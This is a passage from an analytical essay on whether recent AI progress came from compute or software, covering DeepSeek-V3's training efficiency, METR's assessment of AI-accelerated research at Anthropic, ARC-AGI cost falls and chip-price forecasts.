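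The three measures that showed faster progress mostly cover programming and mathematics. Reinforcement learning is easy to apply in these subjects because software can check the answers. Progress on work that is harder to check may not have accelerated at all.

Several changes reached the same models within the same few months, so it is hard to say which one caused the acceleration. Developers did more reinforcement learning, models began to write out long reasoning, and each answer used more inference compute. A trend line through the models' scores can't separate the effects of these changes, and the gains from training and from long reasoning also depended on each other.

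If Ord is right that most of the gain came from inference, part of the acceleration came from a rise in compute that training figures leave out. Researchers could check this by comparing the scores of models from before and after September 2024 when each uses the same number of FLOP per question. Any remaining improvement would have to come from training.

### DeepSeek-V3's shorter run

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, in 2.788 million hours of chip time on Nvidia H800s, or about 58 days on 2,000 chips. Meta used 30.84 million hours, eleven times as many, to train Llama 3.1 405B on more powerful H100s. Export controls had restricted DeepSeek's access to the best chips, and *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) uses the comparison to show that better algorithms can partly make up for limited hardware.

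He credits three design choices. The mixture-of-experts design reduces the operations needed for each token. Multi-headed latent attention keeps a compressed record of earlier text, which saves memory. Mixed-precision training does some of the arithmetic with less exact numbers, which chips can process faster. This method saves chip-hours without reducing the number of operations, so the elevenfold difference in chip-hours doesn't measure the difference in FLOP.

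According to Josephson, DeepSeek's most important innovations work best at scale. If so, a developer with a much smaller budget couldn't have expected the same proportional saving, and DeepSeek got it only because it was already training a model with 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek-V3 would then be an example of software improvements that depend on compute rather than replace it.

The evidence for that classification is fairly weak. Josephson and his colleagues tested a version of GPT-2 with about 165 million parameters, which was too small to show what happens at scale, and they didn't have enough compute to test a full mixture-of-experts design. They based the classification partly on which methods other developers had adopted in large models. Gundlach and colleagues, by contrast, assumed that mixture-of-experts saves the same factor of two at any model size. Some methods clearly help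 small models, since three of them together made the GPT-2 version about 3.5 times as efficient.

The chip-hours also cover only the final runs. DeepSeek tested its design before committing to it, and those trials used compute that isn't in the 2.788 million hours. Meta ran experiments too, so the total compute used to develop the two models may have differed by much less than a factor of eleven, or by more.

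### Compute for experiments

Before a developer starts a training run that takes months, its researchers test many designs, datasets and settings on a smaller scale. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, said in a remark quoted in Transformer that a laboratory wants to be sure of its algorithm before it bets a large amount of compute on it. A better method found this way will count as software progress, but finding it may have used a great deal of compute.

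Josephson and the researcher Tom Davidson disagree about how much compute algorithmic research needs. Josephson thinks the most valuable methods prove useful only at large scale, so laboratories with more compute are more likely to find them. Davidson objects that people can extrapolate from small experiments, and that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed even though few training runs are at the frontier. Josephson accepts that this is a fair point but replies that an experiment on a few hundred H100s, though small next to the training of GPT-4, is enormous by the standards of a few years ago or of most universities.

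Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has proposed a simple equation for how experiments and researchers combine, which Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, adopts:

$$\text{software progress} \propto L^{0.55}\,C^{0.45}$$

*L* is research labour, by people or AI systems, and *C* is R&D compute. Doubling both doubles the pace of progress. Doubling only labour makes progress 1.46 times as fast, because researchers soon have more ideas than they can test, while doubling only compute makes it 1.37 times as fast, because there aren't enough ideas worth testing.

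The exponents are assumptions, and nobody outside the laboratories has the data to measure them well. If they are roughly right, any account of past progress credits software with a good deal of improvement that came from compute. A laboratory could keep its final training runs the same size for years and still depend on growing compute for its improvements.

### A faster year at Anthropic

The most direct evidence comes from METR, which examined Anthropic's internal records and interviewed its staff between 12 August and 29 October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3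 or 3 times.

Much of the public evidence comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores for Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Globaia puts the rates at about 15 points a year before that date and 29 after.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the faster progress, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* also reports. Anthropic's training compute could still have been growing, since METR ruled out only an increase in its growth rate as the explanation. If steady growth in compute brings steady gains, as the logarithmic equations imply, the extra speed must have come from something other than training compute.

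METR's rough guess is that AI systems doing research work accounted for about 80 percent of the progress by October 2026. These systems contributed mainly by assisting researchers rather than working alone. In informal polls, employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive.

Greenblatt's equation allows that answer to be compared with the measured speed-up. Twelve times the labour with unchanged compute would make progress 12^0.55, or about 3.9, times as fast, roughly double METR's estimate. In a July note, METR (2026) had listed reasons why such reports might be too high. AI-written code may be much longer than a person's for the same job, and some of it may be code that nobody would have written without AI. METR also guessed in that note that overall progress would double when researchers became about 3.5 times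 as productive, which matches the equation.

Tadepalli thinks METR gives AI too much credit. When AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, so Anthropic has a strong reason to give them more compute. If labour and R&D compute both double, progress also doubles, and labour accounts for 55 percent of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Applying that 55 percent to METR's 80 percent would give AI labour a share of about 44 percent, consistent with his conclusion that the share is below half.

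Todd estimates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's revenue is growing about tenfold a year, so the company could probably have paid for the compute. But Tadepalli infers the increase in compute from Anthropic's incentives, not from its records. And one could still credit AI for any compute that Anthropic bought only because AI had made compute more useful.

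The speed-up may also be smaller than it looks. Globaia notes that it fell from 1.9× to 1.4× when METR added other companies' models to the analysis. The lower figure could be more accurate if Anthropic had fallen behind in 2025 and then caught up, or too low if other companies had tuned their earlier models to these benchmarks. Like the measures in Epoch AI's test, Anthropic's index consists mostly of tasks whose answers are easy to check.

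The frontier as a whole shows a similar pattern. The best score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index rose from 150 with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 174 with Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. That is about 19 points a year, or 1.4 times the longer-term trend of 14 points a year. This rate depends heavily on a jump in the final month, which may be a one-off.

Writers at the publication Scheme suggest that a single larger training run might have caused a one-time jump at Anthropic, with a lasting speed-up of only 1.2× to 1.5×. METR's finding on training compute is evidence against this, but outsiders can't check it. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the report and, according to METR, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating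 AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR's staff also disagreed about how to interpret the evidence.

### Records that would settle it

None of these cases shows progress without growing compute, because in each of them compute may have grown outside the final training run. To find out, researchers would need a developer's total compute for each year, in FLOP, divided between pre-training, post-training, experiments, generating synthetic training data, running AI systems that do research, and answering customers. Synthetic data needs its own entry because, as Epoch AI points out, it isn't obvious whether to count the compute used to train the larger model that generated it. The same problem arises with distillation.

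Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that laboratories report how they allocate their compute. Its first figures separate safety work, which took 6 percent of Anthropic's R&D compute in one week of July 2026, from everything else. A division between experiments and final runs would be more useful here. To keep the absolute amounts secret, the company could publish it as an index with the first year set at 100.

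With such an index, the dispute between METR and Tadepalli could be settled by calculation. Under Greenblatt's equation, Anthropic would need about 4.7 times as much R&D compute as its earlier trend would have provided for compute alone to double the pace of progress. If it had twice as much, compute would explain about 45 percent of the doubling. If R&D compute had stayed on its old trend, AI labour or better ideas would have to explain nearly all of the doubling.

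A large laboratory could also test the equation by giving two research groups the same staff and AI tools but giving one group a quarter of the other's compute for experiments. After six months, it could compare how much each group had reduced the cost of training a model to a fixed score. The equation predicts that the group with less compute would make a little over half as much progress. If that group did almost as well, experiments would matter less than Josephson and Tadepalli believe, and the case that software can progress without growing compute would be much stronger.

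## How much cheaper chips alone would raise correctness

Suppose someone keeps the same model, software and budget for years while chips get better. If a dollar buys 1.49 times as much computing each year, as Epoch AI estimates for the period since 2023, this person can afford 1.49 times as many attempts each year. Multiplying the number of attempts by *m* then takes *t* years, where

$$t = \frac{\ln m}{\ln 1.49}$$

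A doubling takes 1.7 years, a tenfold increase 5.8 years and a hundredfold increase about 11.5 years. The hundredfold increase could take 9 to 15 years, given Epoch AI's interval of 1.36× to 1.66× a year for the chip trend.

### What the extra attempts would buy

The table uses Brown and colleagues' results for the smaller Llama 3 model on MATH to relate these waiting times to correct answers. It assumes a user who can afford one attempt per problem today. For 100 and 10,000 attempts, the last column uses the selection method that improved most between those two points.

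| Years of chip gains | Attempts per problem | At least one is correct | The returned answer is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 27% | 27% |
| 11.5 | 100 | 83% | 40.5% |
| 23 | 10,000 | 98% | 41.4% |

Going from 100 attempts to 10,000 raises coverage by about 15 points, but it raises the share of correct answers returned by only about one point, or less than a tenth of a point a year. Going from one attempt to 100 raises that share by much more, about 13.5 points. Cheaper chips would therefore help most where people can afford only a few attempts today, or where they have a tool like a proof checker that lets them use the whole gain in coverage.

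Models newer than Llama 3 don't obviously gain more from extra runs. GPT-5's coverage of FrontierMath rose by 1.5 percentage points the last time Epoch AI doubled the number of runs. Improvements in chips take 1.7 years to double the number of runs a fixed budget can buy, so they would add less than a point a year even if the gain from each doubling stopped shrinking.

Using the extra compute for longer runs may work better. At the rough rates in McFadyen and colleagues' tests, multiplying compute by 1.49 each year would add about two points annually on FrontierMath, one on Humanity's Last Exam and 0.02 on HealthBench. The FrontierMath rate comes from only 12 problems, so it could easily be wrong by a point or more.

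### Whether chip gains reach the user

All these figures assume that running a model gets cheaper by the same factor as the chips improve, and that the user gets the whole saving. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) reports only one case in its data where a developer changed the price of a proprietary model after release. A customer who stayed with the same model usually got no more attempts per dollar, however much the chips improved. Someone who runs an openly available model on rented or purchased chips is more likely to benefit.

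Shortages can also offset the gains from cheaper chips. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* warns that demand for computing power may soon exceed supply, especially for AI agents that work through very long texts. Epoch AI expects that a shortage would raise the price of the most capable models and push everyday users towards smaller ones.

But chips' inference performance may be improving faster than their peak speed. Epoch AI found that capacity to run agents grew 4.6× in a year while raw computing capacity grew 2.6×, which leaves an extra factor of about 1.8. If that extra factor came entirely from hardware and recurred every year, a hundredfold increase in attempts would take nearly five years instead of 11.5.

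### Attempts and better models on ARC-AGI-1

Developers have tried both more attempts and better models on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that an early version of o3 scored 75.7 percent on 100 of these puzzles with six attempts per puzzle, and 87.5 percent with 1,024 attempts, which took about 172 times as much compute. The extra compute roughly halved the number of failures. It went into more attempts rather than longer ones, since the token counts imply roughly 56,000 tokens per attempt in both tests. At 1.49× a year, cheaper chips would take almost 13 years to bring the cost of the larger test down to that of the smaller one.

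The dollar cost of the larger test is uncertain because OpenAI never sold this version of o3. *OpenAI's o3 costs way, way more than you think* (Gülen, 2025) reports that ARC Prize first estimated about $3,000 per puzzle and then, in spring 2025, closer to $30,000. ARC Prize had switched to using the price of o1-pro, an expensive earlier model. In December 2025 it switched again, to o3-pro's price of $80 per million tokens, which gives $4,560 per puzzle with 1,024 attempts and $26 with six. For comparison, ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per puzzle.

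In early 2026, about 15 months after the o3 test, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98 percent at $0.52 per puzzle, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*. That is about 8,800 times cheaper than o3, which scored 87.5 percent. Chips improving at 1.49× a year would account for a factor of about 1.65, leaving a factor of about 5,300 for better models, software and pricing. On a logarithmic scale, chips account for between 4 and 6 percent of the fall in cost, whichever of ARC Prize's three estimates one uses. At 1.49× a year, chips alone would have taken 23 years to cut the cost that far.

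The saving can't have come only from cheaper tokens. Even at a dollar per million tokens, $0.52 would pay for only about nine attempts as long as o3's, and o3 made 1,024, so the later model evidently needed far less repetition.

However, using o3's most expensive setting as the starting point rather favors later models. *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025) lists two models from November 2025 that scored about the same as o3, which allows a fairer comparison. The table uses ARC Prize's latest prices for o3.

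| Comparison | Fall in cost | Possible chip share | Left for everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (75.7%, $26) to Gemini 3 Pro (75%, $0.49) | 53× | 1.44× | 37× |
| o3 (87.5%, $4,560) to Gemini 3 Deep Think (87.5%, about $44) | 103× | 1.44× | 72× |
| o3 (87.5%, $4,560) to Gemini 3.1 Pro (98%, $0.52) | 8,800× | 1.65× | 5,300× |

The Deep Think price is a guess based on related models. But even in the comparison with the smallest price fall, chips account for less than a tenth of that fall on a logarithmic scale.

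ARC-AGI-1 may also exaggerate how quickly costs fall in general. When ARC Prize published o3's results, a large ensemble of programs from its low-budget competition could already score 81 percent on another private set of puzzles. OpenAI had trained the tested o3 on 75 percent of the public training puzzles, and later developers had good reason to train their models on similar ones. The 2025 competition, on the harder ARC-AGI-2, drew 1,455 teams, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026).

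More compute for older models would probably not have been enough. ARC Prize noted that scores on its benchmark had risen only from zero with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5 percent with GPT-4o in 2024, and concluded, "You couldn't throw more compute at GPT-4 and get these results." Brute force still had some use, since simple programs that searched through possible rules had reached up to 50 percent years earlier.

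ARC-AGI-1 can't show much about further progress. In ARC Prize's *Results*, which runs to November 2026, ten entries, including Gemini 3.8 Flash from Google's line of cheaper models, all score 98.5 percent.

GPT-6 Astra scored nearly perfectly on ARC-AGI-3 with OpenAI's context-management features and lower without them. According to R&D World, the test cost $18,817 with the features and $26,098 without them, a saving of 28 percent. More computing is therefore unlikely to explain the higher score, though cost measures computing imperfectly because providers charge less for text a model has already processed. Better chips alone would take about ten months to cut the cost by as much, and they would not raise the score.

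### The price of the same score

Gundlach and colleagues looked for a more general trend in model prices from April 2024 to November 2025. They multiplied the tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest available price per token, then estimated how the cost of reaching a given score changed over time. Counting all the tokens matters because a reasoning model can be cheap per token but expensive per answer.

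The main analysis covers models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. The cost of a given score fell by a factor of about 5.3 a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7 on a practice version of AIME. The estimate for SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, was 4.7, but it was based on only 13 data points and was also consistent with no fall.

To isolate the effect of algorithms, the researchers used open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Companies compete to run these models, so prices should stay close to the cost of running them. The cost of reaching a given score fell about 4.6× a year on GPQA Diamond and 4.7× on AIME. After removing the effect of cheaper hardware, the researchers attributed a little over 3× a year to algorithms, with 90 percent intervals from about 1.5× to 7× or 8×.

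The paper's hardware adjustment is slightly inconsistent. It divides by about 1.43, treating its source's 30 percent annual gain in performance per dollar as a 30 percent fall in cost. A 30 percent gain means dividing by 1.3, the figure that *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives for the same work. With Epoch AI's newer estimate of 1.49×, algorithms would still account for about 3.1× a year. Chips would then account for roughly a quarter of the fall for open models, a much larger share than on ARC-AGI-1.

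Chips' share of the fall in cost also depends on which models are compared. On GPQA Diamond, the cost of a given score fell about 31× a year in the highest range of scores but only 1.7× in the lowest. Chip gains of 1.49× a year would explain 12 percent of the faster fall and about 75 percent of the slower one. When the researchers included every open model instead of only the best value for money, the cost fell 1.2× a year, less than expected from chip gains alone. They suspect that many developers were aiming for speed or other abilities that GPQA doesn't measure.

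*The Price of Progress* defines algorithmic progress broadly enough to include distillation, which trains small models on the answers of larger ones. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) argues that distillation is the main reason for the 3× rate. As the largest models improve, the small ones improve too and reach scores that used to require a much bigger model. The essay also notes that engineering improvements have limits, since a chip can't be busy more than 100 percent of the time. Its author claims no expertise in training language models, and the essay doesn't measure distillation's share. If the argument is right, low prices for small models depend partly on continued spending on better large ones.

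The essay also breaks down a fall in training costs over a much longer period. Karpathy's small model nanochat cost $73 to train and matches GPT-2, which cost about $43,000 to train seven years earlier. The author guesses that this 600-fold saving is the product of 6× from hardware, 5× from learning algorithms, 2.5× from engineering and 8× from data. On a logarithmic scale, hardware would account for 28 percent of the saving.

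### Whether high inference costs will last

Ord worries that progress now depends on longer answers, which users pay for every time, whereas training is paid for once. Epoch AI replies that the cost of a given level of capability falls very roughly 5× to 10× a year, as smaller models come to match larger ones, models reason in fewer words, and engineers find cheaper ways to generate each token. In Epoch AI's example, which assumes the fastest rate, a task that costs $50,000 when an AI system first manages it would cost $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. If only chips improved, the same fall would take 11.5 years.

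Epoch AI doesn't assume that this rate will last. Models below some size may not be capable agents, however well developers train them. Heavily distilled models also seem more brittle, and benchmarks may make them look better than they are.

*The Price of Progress* supports both sides. A fixed level of performance became 5 to 10 times cheaper each year, but the cost of running whichever model was best rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. Artificial Analysis (2026) found the same pattern on a smaller scale in September. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same token price as its predecessor and scored three points higher on the company's index, but each task cost about 40 percent more, partly because the model wrote more.

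Gundlach and colleagues also estimated how fast scores improved among the best-value models at a fixed cost per test. On GPQA Diamond, the pace fell by about half, which supports Ord's view that higher spending per answer matters a lot. On AIME and SWE-bench Verified, it fell by only 15 to 20 percent. The researchers suggest reinforcement learning may have helped more on these two without directly raising costs.

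Redwood Research argued that whether a high cost is a burden also depends on the alternative, and proposed a comparison with human labour. On ARC-AGI-1, o3 cost about five times as much as a person at its cheap setting and 900 times as much at its expensive one. Gemini 3.1 Pro cost about a tenth as much as a person. Ord's concern applies most strongly to frontier systems, whose costs have not yet had time to fall.

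### If spending or software stopped

Cheaper chips also let developers train better models, which could matter more than extra attempts. The table gives a rough forecast based on Ho and colleagues' central estimate that better software divides the compute needed for a given capability by about six each year. It assumes that capability rises with the logarithm of the product of training compute and this software gain.

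| What continues | Annual growth | Pace compared with recent years |
|---|---|---|
| Spending, chips and software | 30× | 100% |
| Chips and software, with flat spending | 8.9× | 64% |
| Spending and chips, with frozen software | 5× | 47% |
| Chips only | 1.49× | 12% |

With chips alone, developers would need about eight and a half years to make as much progress as they have recently made in one. They would need about six years if software has been improving only 2× a year, and almost 14 if it has been improving 50× a year.

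Because compute and software depend on each other, the table probably overstates progress with flat spending and may understate it with frozen software.

Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and was spending at a rate of close to $40 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026. If Anthropic had kept its 2023 budget, better chips would have given it roughly 3.4 times as much computing power by then as it had in 2023. With the higher spending, it could buy about 300 times as much as in 2023, assuming its costs followed the chip trend.

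Epoch AI thinks the current trends in training compute, power and cost can continue through 2030 if both spending and software keep growing. Grok 4 cost about $500 million to train in 2025, and after five more years of 3.5× growth a year, a frontier run would cost roughly $260 billion. With a constant budget, five years of chip gains would multiply training compute by seven, compared with more than 3,000 if compute kept growing 5× a year.

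Ord expects a noticeable slowdown from 2027. This doesn't directly contradict Epoch AI's forecast, which is about the resources that go into AI. Compute could keep growing while each increase brought less improvement, or while more of the improvement depended on answers that are expensive to produce.

Plans for data centres are an early sign of whether compute growth will continue. According to Epoch AI, the largest known site has the capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, and Meta plans to have one with 3.7 million by January 2028. That is growth of about 2.2× a year, so bigger sites alone would not keep training compute on its 5× trend. Developers could also use several sites for one run or devote a larger share of a site's capacity to training. If training compute grew only as fast as the largest site, Epoch AI's forecast would fail well before 2030.

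Costs on ARC-AGI-3 could test Epoch AI's claim that prices fall 5× to 10× a year. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect result cost $18,817 in September 2026. If the claim holds, some model should match that result for about $1,900 to $3,800 by September 2027. Chip gains alone would lower the cost only to about $12,600.

A test of Ord's forecast would have to control for cost. Each year, researchers could record the best score on new problems at any price and the best score for less than, say, $1 per task. If both kept rising at their old pace after 2027, Ord would be wrong. If only the score at any price kept rising, progress would be coming from spending more per answer, as he expects.
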